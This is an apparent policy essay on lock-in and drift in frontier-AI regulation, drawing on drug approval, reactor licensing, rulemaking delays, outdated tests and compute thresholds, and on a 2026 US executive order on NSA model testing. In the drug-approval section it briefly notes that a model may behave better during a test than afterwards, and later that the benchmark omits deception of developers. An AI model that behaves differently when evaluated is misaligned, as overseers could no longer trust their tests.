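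It is less clear that the three phases are locked in. They have lasted more than sixty years, but critics disagree about what should replace them, and the evidence gathered in each phase has changed a good deal. According to Carpenter and Ezell, most or all new drugs in some fields are now approved on surrogate endpoints. These are measurements, such as tumour growth, that stand in for survival or health and are available sooner. The FDA began accepting them without abolishing the phases, though researchers still dispute whether they are good enough.

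### What drug approval depends on

Carpenter and Ezell use "approval regulation" for a regime in which the regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a product may go ahead. The two powers reinforce each other. A company follows the FDA's instructions on how to run a trial because it needs the FDA to accept the result. It also has reason to stay on good terms with the agency, since its newest drugs tend to earn the most and it will soon submit another application.

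They then list the conditions that make this workable for drugs, and ask how far frontier AI meets them.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A definite thing to approve | A particular molecule | A model whose behaviour changes with further training or added software |
| Firms the regulator can identify | Each application has a sponsor | Developers are few, but deployers are many, and cheaper training could add more developers |
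| Tests for recognised harms | Decades of data on problems such as liver damage | No well-established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| Testing that outsiders can see | The FDA, hospitals and funders know that a trial is under way | Developers keep uneven records and share them reluctantly |
| Development that is hard to hide | Insurers and prescribers rarely deal in unapproved drugs | A laboratory may keep a model quiet, though data centres could detect large training runs |
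| Institutions that support the regulator | Established medical professions and liability law | Equivalents are at an early stage |

The lack of good tests may be the most serious difference. A drug reviewer knows to look at the liver, and a trial with enough patients gives a usable estimate of how often the drug damages it. Nobody can estimate the frequency of an AI catastrophe this way. Assessors can try to provoke dangerous behaviour, but they tend to try what they have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests of financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than afterwards.

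Observation is also expensive. Carpenter and Ezell point out that US government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Even drug companies, which are closely supervised, often fail to deliver promised studies once their product is on sale. For drugs approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later.

The timing of the decision is also a problem. A failed drug does no harm on a shelf, but a thief can copy the weights of an unreleased model and use them. A regulator who waits until the developer asks to launch has no control over that danger. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of also requiring approval for large training runs or data centres, which would take an AI regulator well beyond the FDA's model.

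They do not think any of this makes approval impossible. Drug approval took most of a century to develop, and lighter measures such as registration and incident reports could help officials learn what to test. But they caution that the FDA gained its powers after people had died, and its critics could study what went wrong. If the worst AI risks are as bad as some researchers fear, waiting for a disaster like the sulfanilamide poisonings would be a poor way to learn.

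### Reactor rules that assume water

The United States began licensing nuclear power plants without an accident prompting it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the technology to private companies, and the Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting and licensing reactors. The engineers with the most experience worked for the Navy, where Admiral Hyman Rickover's group had developed a compact submarine reactor cooled by ordinary water under pressure. The same group led work on the first large civilian plant, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which started up in 1957. In *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan argued that this head start helped light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water, beat designs that might have turned out better.

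The Commission's reactor rules reflected the kind of plant it had already licensed. Its 1971 general design criteria set minimum requirements for water-cooled plants similar to those, and offered only guidance for other types. A 1974 rule on emergency cooling required designers to show that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit in an accident.

This gives the designer of a light-water reactor a definite number to calculate. But some molten-salt designs dissolve the fuel in the coolant and have no tubes, so their developers have to negotiate with the regulator over what counts as equivalent protection. Other rules, such as those on how many operators must be on shift, were written for large conventional plants, so developers of small or unusual ones had to request exemptions.

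All this made other designs slower and riskier to license, but it did not exclude them. A gas-cooled plant at Fort St. Vrain in Colorado got a licence and sold electricity until 1989, though it broke down often. Many utilities had also ordered light-water reactors before the 1971 criteria. The licensing rules therefore probably strengthened a lead that the Navy's work and early orders had already created.

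In 2019, Congress tried to make the rules less dependent on one technology. It told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over licensing in 1975, to write a framework for advanced reactors of any type by the end of 2027. The result is Part 53 of the NRC's regulations. Under the version that the NRC proposed in October 2024, applicants would identify the safety functions their design needs and use risk analysis to show that the design would keep radiation within set limits. The framework is optional and leaves the older routes, Parts 50 and 52, open, an arrangement that Mahoney and Thelen call layering.

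Several developers did not wait for Part 53. In December 2023 the NRC gave Kairos Power permission under Part 50 to build a test reactor cooled by molten salt, the first reactor without water cooling that it had approved for construction in more than fifty years. TerraPower also used Part 50 when it applied in March 2024 to build a sodium-cooled plant in Wyoming. These companies made progress because the old rules were flexible, and a company halfway through one process has little reason to start another. The effect of Part 53 will depend on whether later applicants choose it, and on whether the NRC's reviewers, who trained on light-water reactors, stop asking for the same calculations.

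### From Mythos to Executive Order 14409

A scare about what a model could do triggered the assessment regime for frontier AI in the United States. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners, such as Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could fix their software before other developers built models with similar abilities.

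Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, responded by calling financial executives to an urgent meeting, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. By early May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, was suggesting that developers release such models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

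Some government work on AI testing predated Mythos. One source told Axios that officials had started on a framework for testing by the Pentagon before the model appeared, although it concerned AI for use by federal, state and local governments (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026). The Commerce Department also had voluntary testing agreements, and it added Google, Microsoft and xAI to them in the same week as Hassett's remark, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

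An order was ready for signature on 21 May. It would have let developers volunteer a model for government testing up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. President Trump postponed the order a few hours before the signing, saying he disliked parts of it and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. According to PPC Land (2026), Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had reportedly objected to parts of the draft, while OpenAI supported it. Some critics feared that a 90-day review would delay products or stop companies from sharing models with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

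Trump signed the revised order on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, compared it with the earlier version and found only two notable differences. The revised order cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30, although some in the industry had wanted 14, and added the secretary of commerce to the officials whom the agencies must consult. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks may have won the dispute over the delay but lost the larger one.

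### What the order does

The process starts with the classified cyber benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying and code-breaking, consults other officials and then decides whether a model has reached the threshold to be a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask during development whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives the model, under rules protecting confidentiality and intellectual property. The government and the developer then choose together which partners get early access, to help protect services such as banks and hospitals.

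The order leaves out much of the substance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it does not define a covered model, provide new money, or specify who will do some of the technical work. The report also warns that major developers could decline to take part and that the review might be too short to find the risks.

Section 3(c) rules out the FDA model that Hassett had suggested, stating that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing AI models. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the same section nevertheless lays the groundwork for a mandatory system. The restriction also applies only to what officials do under that section. Section 5 of the order, in the Federal Register text, preserves whatever authority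 agencies already have under other laws.

The export controls on Mythos and Fable, which followed ten days later, rested on one of those other laws. On 26 June OpenAI said that it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, recounts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the administration cleared a broad launch in early July, and infers that OpenAI had taken note of Anthropic's treatment. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation also describes the result as a preapproval regime in *What Should Be Done* (2026). OpenAI did not say that it had acted out of fear, and it had reasons to want good relations with the government anyway. But it is hard for a company to refuse a request from officials who have just restricted a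 competitor's product.

### How much of this came from Mythos?

Of the order's choices, the focus on hacking is most clearly due to the trigger. The benchmark does not cover biological weapons or a model's tendency to deceive its developers, although President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered a wider range of safety concerns. Hacking is also a sensible place to start by Carpenter and Ezell's criteria, because an examiner can see whether a model broke into a test network. That is closer to measuring liver damage than to estimating the chance of a catastrophe. But if a model were dangerous only in biology, the government's test would not address the hazard, and its developer would be in much the same position as a molten-salt company facing a rule about fuel tubes.

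The idea of trusted partners also appears to come from Mythos. Anthropic had already chosen organisations to receive a dangerous model early so that they could repair their software, and the order gave officials a part in a similar selection. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 additional organisations, following work with the US government and others. It seems more likely that the drafters copied the company's programme than that they arrived at the same idea independently within weeks, though the resemblance does not prove it.

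The choice of the NSA owes as much to existing expertise. A threat from hacking naturally led officials to an agency that specialises in it, but the agency also had to be ready. A former federal official told CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* (2026) that earlier government testing had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, and that agencies now felt able to take a model and examine it themselves. With an intelligence agency in charge, a classified benchmark was a predictable result. (The NSA director also both helps set the standard and applies it, an arrangement that the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises.)

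Mythos explains much less about why the framework is voluntary. The administration had come to office opposing AI regulation, and the Commerce Department's agreements already gave it a way to test models without regulation. In August, Semafor reported that the detailed framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. The 30-day period seems to have come from bargaining between officials who had proposed 90 days and companies that wanted 14. No published account ties the figure to how long an examiner needs to measure a model's hacking ability.

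### Signs that the first form will last

Executive Order 14409 is, in principle, among the easiest parts of the American regime to change. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months before Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The testing period in the draft of Trump's order was cut by two-thirds in twelve days. If the order is still in force in 2028, that alone will be little evidence of lock-in, because the president who signed it will still be in office and may still support it.

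An attempt to change the arrangement would provide more informative evidence. If the next scare concerns biology, officials might create a separate test run by scientists who know the subject, which would suggest that the emphasis on hacking was only a starting point. Or they might give the problem to the NSA because it already has the secure computers, the staff and contacts with the developers. That would be lock-in if biologists had shown that another body could do the job better and the NSA's position blocked the change.

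If Congress passes the FRONTIER, SAFE AI or MONITOR proposal and the new regulator designs its own assessment, the NSA's early role will have mattered less than it now seems. If legislators instead adopt the classified benchmark or the 30-day period because developers have already planned around it, the order will have shaped a law that is much harder to repeal than the order itself. A dedicated budget for the testing would also suggest permanence, since the order relies on existing funds.

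When OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6, it said it did not believe that this kind of process "should become the long-term default", as RANE (2026) reported. If OpenAI builds its release schedule around the process and later defends it against a replacement, that would be an example of the increasing-returns mechanism.

The programme's scope may already be under pressure to grow. On the day of the signing, the White House said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" (Fortune, 2026). By late August, the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" of them, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Wanting access does not make it a requirement, but agencies often find it easier to extend a programme they run than to hand it over.

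Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration planned to give details of the framework only to participating companies. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials have updated the benchmark since August. The NSA could publish the date of each revision without revealing the tests. Congress could then ask about the benchmark after a long gap between revisions, though a gap would not prove that the benchmark was out of date.

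## How long does revision take in practice?

A long gap between revisions of a test is hard to interpret without knowing roughly how long a revision normally takes. Most of the evidence comes from US federal agencies, and legal scholars have argued since the early 1990s about whether rulemaking there has become too slow. The European Union's AI Act is a recent case from AI.

Officials may take years to write the first rule on a subject, revise an existing rule, or bring a finished rule into force. These delays have different causes, though people often call them all slow regulation. Most published figures on the speed of regulation mix first rules with revisions.

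### The argument that rulemaking has ossified

An American agency usually makes a binding rule by "notice and comment". It publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, invites the public to respond, and then publishes a final rule with an explanation. It must normally do the same to amend or repeal the rule.

The legal scholar McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, argued that rulemaking, once a simple procedure, had become rigid and burdensome. He mainly blamed the courts. In the early 1970s, judges began taking a "hard look" at new rules, expecting an agency to explain its decision in detail, justify any change in policy and consider alternatives. Presidents also had the White House budget office review drafts, and Congress required studies of each rule's paperwork and its effects on small businesses. An agency that expected a lawsuit had to prepare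 an answer to every serious objection before publishing the rule.

McGarity expected agencies to respond by issuing fewer rules, taking longer over them and abandoning more proposals. He also thought they would increasingly make policy through guidance and other documents that do not go through public comment.

Car safety was the best-known example. In 1966, Congress authorized officials to require safer designs before cars went on sale. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst found that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had largely given up on this by the mid-1970s and was ordering recalls instead. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) cites Mashaw and Harfst's count of the agency's court cases, which found that it lost six of twelve over its rules but only one over a recall.

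One of those rules required cars to protect occupants automatically in a crash, for example with airbags. The law required objective standards, and in 1972 a federal appeals court sent the rule back because the agency had not specified the test dummy precisely enough for repeated tests to give the same result. If an AI law also required objective standards, a court might reject a test that relied on skilled examiners trying to provoke dangerous behaviour for a similar reason.

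Recalls were easier to defend in court because the agency could point to a defect in cars already on the road. But that evidence often came from crashes, which the 1966 law was supposed to prevent.

The courts also made it harder to remove a rule. NHTSA rescinded a later version of the crash-protection requirement in 1981, and the Supreme Court overturned the decision in 1983 because the agency had not explained it adequately.

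The American arrangements for frontier AI seem to fit McGarity's prediction that agencies would avoid rulemaking. The testing agreements, Executive Order 14409 and the White House accord all came about without notice and comment. However, the administration opposed binding AI rules, so it might have chosen the same instruments even if rulemaking had been quick.

### Sixteen rules from start to finish

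In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to measure how long agencies take to issue rules. It followed sixteen randomly chosen major or otherwise significant rules issued between January 2006 and May 2008, two from each of eight offices in the Department of Transportation, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the FDA and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

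The sixteen rules took just over four years on average from the start of work to the final rule, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. A few very slow rules raised the average, and half took three years or less. SEC rules averaged just over one year, Transportation rules just over three, EPA rules five and a half, and FDA rules seven. The sample is too small to represent federal rulemaking as a whole.

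| Rule | Months before proposal | Months from proposal to final rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription drug labels (FDA) | 106 | 61 | 167 |
| Dietary supplements (FDA) | 73 | 51 | 124 |
| Surface water treatment (EPA) | 48 | 29 | 77 |
| Fuel economy of light trucks (NHTSA) | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Human space flight (Federal Aviation Administration) | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| Mutual fund data (SEC) | 8 | 5 | 13 |

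Across all sixteen rules, agencies spent more than 60 per cent of the time on work before the proposal. The true share may be higher, because the starting dates are the agencies' own estimates and staff had sometimes worked on an issue for years before the rulemaking officially began.

GAO did not compare first rules with revisions, but its cases suggest that revisions are not always quicker. The slowest rule changed the format of drug labels that the FDA already regulated, while the rule on human space flight covered a new industry and took less than two years. The light-truck rule, one of a series of revisions going back to the 1970s, took 28 months. Regular practice may have helped NHTSA work faster, although one example is not enough to show this.

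Procedural requirements caused only part of the delay. Officials told GAO that complex subjects and changing priorities also slowed them down, and that rules with deadlines set by Congress or a court could move ahead of others. GAO reviewed 139 major rules and found that most triggered only a few of the analyses that might apply. The agencies had so few records of staff time that GAO could not determine how much delay each requirement caused.

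### Forty years of rules at the Interior Department

Yackee and Yackee tested McGarity's argument on a much larger scale. They collected the 2,792 proposals that the Department of the Interior put out for public comment from 1950 to 1990 and matched them to 2,718 final rules. They chose the department because its four main rule-writing agencies existed throughout the period, and because it regulates subjects as different as mining, grazing and protests in national parks. They compared the years up to 1975 with the years after, when ossification was supposed to have set in.

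The department proposed an average of 72 rules a year from 1955 to 1975 and 111 a year from 1976 to 1990. The number of final rules rose from 62 to 94 a year. In both periods the department finished nearly nine in ten of the rules it proposed.

About four-fifths of the increase in proposals came from the Fish and Wildlife Service, which had to decide what species to protect under the Endangered Species Act of 1973. Proposals from the rest of the department rose by only about 13 per cent, but that is still not the decline McGarity predicted.

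Rulemaking did become slower. Before 1976, the department finished about 80 per cent of its rules within 200 days of proposing them, compared with about 40 per cent afterwards. The time needed to finish 90 per cent of its rules rose from about one year to about two. Very long delays were rare, however, and only seventeen rules took five years or more.

The public benefited from the extra time. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because the agency had begun to answer comments. In 1959 it could dispose of them with a phrase like "consideration having been given to all relevant matters presented". A developer who objected to an AI test, or a member of the public who thought it too weak, would learn very little from such a phrase.

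In an earlier study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, Yackee and Yackee (2010) examined every active federal agency that wrote rules between 1983 and 2006. They found that rules subject to extra procedures did not generally take longer to finish, and may even have been quicker. The advantage seemed to fade or reverse for proposals that had already been pending for a long time. They suggest that the procedures lead agencies to concentrate on rules that matter to politicians. If so, the results may partly reflect political support for those rules, and extra procedures would not necessarily speed up a rule that lacks it.

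Other research supports this. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a study that examined 150 EPA rules and found hardly any connection between White House review and how long a rule took. William Jordan examined 61 cases in which the federal appeals court in Washington sent a rule back to the agency between 1985 and 1995. In all but five, the agency later recovered at least part of what it had wanted, often by explaining the rule better.

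### Rules that nobody proposed

The Interior data cannot show how many rules officials wanted but never proposed. Suppose an agency has ideas for ten rules but drops four because it expects to lose in court over them. If it proposes and finishes the other six, its completion rate is 100 per cent, even though fear of losing in court stopped four rules. Yackee and Yackee acknowledge that they could not test for this kind of deterrence.

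Their measurements also start at the proposal, because the earlier work leaves few public records. The GAO figures suggest that this omission could be serious. If agencies after 1975 spent longer preparing to defend their rules, much of the extra time would have come before the proposal, so the study would not have measured it.

McGarity told Yackee and Yackee that they had misunderstood his claim. He meant that rulemaking was worse than it should be, but they had tested whether it was worse than it used to be. They tried to check whether the need for rules had grown by looking at how often Congress mentioned each agency and at public support for government action. Neither measure suggests a large unmet demand for rules at Interior, but both are too general to show whether a particular safety rule was needed.

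In the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, the legal scholar Richard Pierce proposes that experts on each agency judge when rulemaking takes too long, and says that many of them consider ossification a serious problem. Experts may remember the worst cases best, but they are also the most likely to know about ideas an agency dropped before publishing anything.

Both sides could be right about different rules. Most of Interior's proposals probably had little in common with a technical safety standard that car manufacturers were ready to fight in court. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would ask officials to set requirements for a few wealthy companies with excellent lawyers, on questions where the evidence is uncertain. That sounds more like car safety than like most of Interior's work. A minor correction to a reporting form could still take only a few months.

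### Europe's missing standards

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, shows how long a first set of technical standards can take. Companies that provide "high-risk" systems, which include software for sorting job applications and assessing people's credit, must manage their risks, use suitable data, keep records and allow for human oversight. The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. Under Article 40, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the duties that standard covers once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

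These standards are for high-risk systems and do not specify how to test frontier models for catastrophic risks. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties and a code of practice. The high-risk standards are still a useful case because an American regulator that relied on outside bodies to write its tests could face similar delays.

In May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the European Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write AI standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data, human oversight and cybersecurity. The standards were due by 30 April 2025. The two organisations' joint committee on AI, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, is made up of experts from national standards bodies.

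The committee missed the deadline. Legislators did not settle the text of the Act until early 2024, so the experts had to start writing standards for a law that was still changing. They could borrow from existing international standards, but many of those helped organisations manage their own risks, while the Act was meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The usual procedure is also long. Experts try to reach consensus on a draft, national bodies comment and vote on it in a public enquiry, and the committee addresses the comments before a final vote. The Commission then decides whether to cite the standard.

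The quality management draft was the first to reach public enquiry, at the end of October 2025, six months after the whole set had been due. That month CEN and CENELEC decided to let small groups finish the most delayed drafts and to skip the final vote if the public enquiry went well. They aimed to make the main standards available in the last quarter of 2026, about a year and a half late, not counting any time the Commission needed to assess and cite them.

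Companies can legally comply without a harmonised standard, but they then have to work out for themselves what the law requires and persuade an authority that they got it right. The Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" under certain conditions if the standards organisations fail to deliver.

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The duties would start six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, but no later than two final dates. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, provisionally agreed to drop this condition and start the duties on those final dates. Both institutions still had to approve the agreement formally before it could become law.

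| High-risk systems | Original start | Start agreed in May 2026 | Postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Parts of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The fixed dates have an important advantage over the Commission's first idea, under which the duties would have started when the standards were ready or on a final date, whichever came first. Many of the experts on standards committees work for companies that will have to follow the rules, and some of those companies would have gained from each month of delay before the final date.

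The standards were delayed while a first rule was being written, and the postponement delayed bringing one into force, so neither shows how long JTC 21 would take to revise a standard that companies were already using. A revision would usually also require a new draft, a public enquiry and another decision by the Commission, so it could easily take years, although the committee would have an existing text to work from.

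The Omnibus also shows that legislators can move quickly. Negotiators agreed on the new dates less than six months after the Commission proposed them. Many companies wanted more time, and the old timetable was hard to defend when the standards were missing. As Tsebelis's theory would predict, vetoes did not slow a change that all the players preferred. A proposal to make the duties stricter might have met much more resistance in the same institutions.

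### From final rule to working rule

Companies also need time to comply with a rule after it is final. If a regulator replaced a test for biological risks, assessors would have to learn the new one and developers might have to redo evaluations of models they were about to release. Most of the published figures leave this period out. GAO stopped counting when an agency published its final rule. Yackee and Yackee did the same, and their figures also exclude any later suspension by a court.

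American elections can add to the delay. GAO found that whenever the White House had changed parties since 1981, the new administration had recommended that agencies postpone and reconsider recently published rules. A rule on frontier models completed in December 2028 might therefore still not be in force the following spring, even if it had taken only a year to write.

### How far AI moves in the meantime

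METR tests AI models independently of their developers. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, has a clear goal and a result that someone can check.

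METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment. It examined internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

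The result depends on how one analyses the data. Lorica reports 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of treating the benchmarks, and 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Anthropic could also redact confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders can therefore check only part of the reasoning behind the estimate.

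Even so, the comparison with rulemaking is worrying. If progress continued at twice the earlier rate, the technology would advance as much in the four years it took to write a rule as it used to in eight. At 1.4 times the earlier rate, it would advance as much as it used to in five to six years. An agency that needed four years for each revision could not keep even to the three-year interval in the earlier revision model, let alone the 1.9-year interval for a technology moving twice as fast, unless it started each revision long before finishing the last.

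METR's estimate does not show that every test goes out of date twice as fast, because a model can get much better at programming without its safeguards changing. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds a clear acceleration on several measures, but warns that it may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify. METR's estimate is therefore probably more relevant to the NSA's cyber benchmark than to judging whether a developer manages its risks well.

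Officials can change that benchmark without notice and comment, which should save them a lot of time. They still need to find out that it is outdated and build a better one, which may be getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

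## What happens when a threshold or test goes out of date?

While officials revise an outdated rule, companies keep complying with it. Sometimes this does little harm, but it did a good deal of harm in the three cases below. The revision was late for a different reason in each case.

### Sixteen lifeboats for any large ship

In 1894 the Board of Trade, the British department responsible for merchant shipping, set the number of lifeboats a ship needed by its gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume. The top category covered all ships of 10,000 tons or more. Each needed 16 boats hung ready for launching, with a total volume of at least 5,500 cubic feet. If those boats could not hold everyone on board, the owner had to add boats or rafts with another three-quarters of that volume. At ten cubic feet a person, the full requirement was room for about 960 people.

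The table was already out of date when it was introduced, because Cunard's *Campania*, at nearly 13,000 tons, had entered service the year before. The *Titanic* measured 46,328 tons in 1912, and the table's last row still applied to it. Its owners provided 20 boats, more than the law required, with room for 1,178 people. About 2,200 people were on board when the ship sank, and about 1,500 of them died.

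The Board could have extended the table without asking Parliament. Sir Alfred Chalmers, its nautical adviser until 1911, told the British inquiry that he had considered this and decided against it. He said Atlantic liners had a good safety record, their watertight compartments had improved, and a crew could not launch many more boats in time. An advisory committee the Board consulted in 1911 recommended a longer table, with concessions for ships that had good compartments. Officials were still considering its recommendation when the *Titanic* sailed.

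The main obstacle was therefore a mistaken belief, which makes the lifeboat rule a weaker example of lock-in than it first appears, but it is a very good example of drift. In January 1914, an international conference agreed that a ship must have a lifeboat place for everyone on board. A rule based on the number of people does not need updating each time someone builds a bigger ship.

### A car test that carmakers learned

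European officials measured the fuel consumption of new cars with a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). Its urban part dated from 1970, and regulators added a faster section in the early 1990s. A technician drove the car on rollers for about 20 minutes at an average of about 34 kilometres an hour, and accelerated slowly, taking 26 seconds to reach 50 from a standstill. The rules also allowed carmakers to prepare the car, for instance by fully charging its battery before the test.

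The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official results with fuel records from drivers and leasing companies. In its series *From Laboratory to Road*, it found that new cars sold in 2001 used about 9 per cent more fuel on the road than in the test, and those sold in 2015 about 42 per cent more. Official carbon dioxide emissions from the average new car fell by about 30 per cent over those years, from 170 grams a kilometre to 120. Adjusted for the gap, emissions on the road fell by only about 8 per cent.

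Driving habits had not changed nearly enough to explain this. But in 2009 the EU had adopted binding emission targets, with fines, and carmakers could meet them by improving the car or just its test results.

A United Nations working group adopted a more demanding replacement, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), in March 2014. The EU applied it to new types of car from September 2017 and to all new cars a year later. The change took time partly because many countries had to agree and partly because another law relied on the old test. The EU's target of 95 grams of CO2 per kilometre assumed NEDC measurements. The same car scored worse on WLTP, so switching tests would have tightened the target without a vote. The Commission's scientists had to write software to convert WLTP results into NEDC ones during the changeover.

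The new test narrowed the gap, but the gap then widened again. Among new cars in Germany, the ICCT found that it grew from about 8 per cent in 2018 to 14 per cent in 2022.

Volkswagen went beyond legal preparation for emissions tests. In September 2015 it admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that could detect a test and run the pollution controls properly only during it. A stricter limit would not have exposed the software, because the cars would have passed that test too.

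### The twelve-second flame

California's Technical Bulletin 117, a 1975 furniture standard, required the foam inside a couch to withstand a small open flame for twelve seconds. Manufacturers usually met it by adding flame-retardant chemicals. Because California is a large market, many sold the same furniture across the country. *Novel and High Volume Use Flame Retardants in US Couches* (Stapleton et al., 2012) reports tests of foam from 102 American couches, which found retardants in 85 per cent of them.

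The test used bare foam, but a sofa fire usually starts in the fabric. By the time the foam catches fire, the flames are much larger than the test flame. Researchers had doubted the benefit of treated foam since the 1980s, and the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission later found that it gave no meaningful extra protection. Chemicals from the foam also escaped into household dust, and scientists linked some of them to cancer and to effects on children's development.

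State legislators tried several times to change the rule and failed. Citizens for Fire Safety, a group that campaigned against the changes, presented itself as a coalition of fire professionals and others. In 2012, the *Chicago Tribune* revealed that its only members were the chemical companies Albemarle, Chemtura and ICL. One of the group's witnesses, a burns surgeon, had told legislators about a baby killed in a fire, but the newspaper could find no such case.

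Governor Jerry Brown ordered a revision that June. In November 2013 the state bureau adopted a new test, in which a smouldering cigarette is placed on fabric over foam, and manufacturers had to comply from January 2015. Most could meet it without flame retardants. Chemtura sued unsuccessfully to keep the flame test, pointing out that the new one did not deal with open flames.

This case meets all three criteria for lock-in. Reformers had tried repeatedly to change the rule, a more realistic test was available, and companies that sold the chemicals helped block it. The old rule had stood for 37 years, and the revision took 17 months, so the technical work was a small part of the delay.

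### What a compute threshold stands for

Regulators of frontier AI have mostly based their thresholds on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before they start training, and for several years it predicted capability fairly well. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that larger training runs reduced a model's prediction errors at a steady, measurable rate, so regulators could roughly foresee what the next model would do from the resources used to train it. The runs also needed scarce chips, which only a few rich companies could buy.

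Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate and reduce that risk. The main US bills and California's law set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. An earlier California bill used the same figure, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) observes that no research had shown that models become especially dangerous at that level. The bill's supporters were trying to pick out the generation after GPT-4.

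The link between training compute and capability has since loosened. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Such a model does better with more time to think, even though its training compute stays the same. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the much smaller o1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and would almost certainly have fallen outside the California bill.

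Better algorithms also weaken the link between training compute and capability, because developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on about 2.8 million hours of chip time, or roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is well under both the European and the American thresholds. R1, a reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, rivalled o1 in early 2025.

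Even counting the operations has become harder. Developers once used about 99 per cent of training compute on the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025 observers put the share used in later stages at 10 to 20 per cent and expected it to grow. A regulator has to decide whether to count the compute used to generate artificial training data or to run experiments that failed. If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, the regulator also has to decide whether a model built to that design is covered. Different states could decide these questions differently, and a developer near the threshold would have good reason to prefer the most lenient answer.

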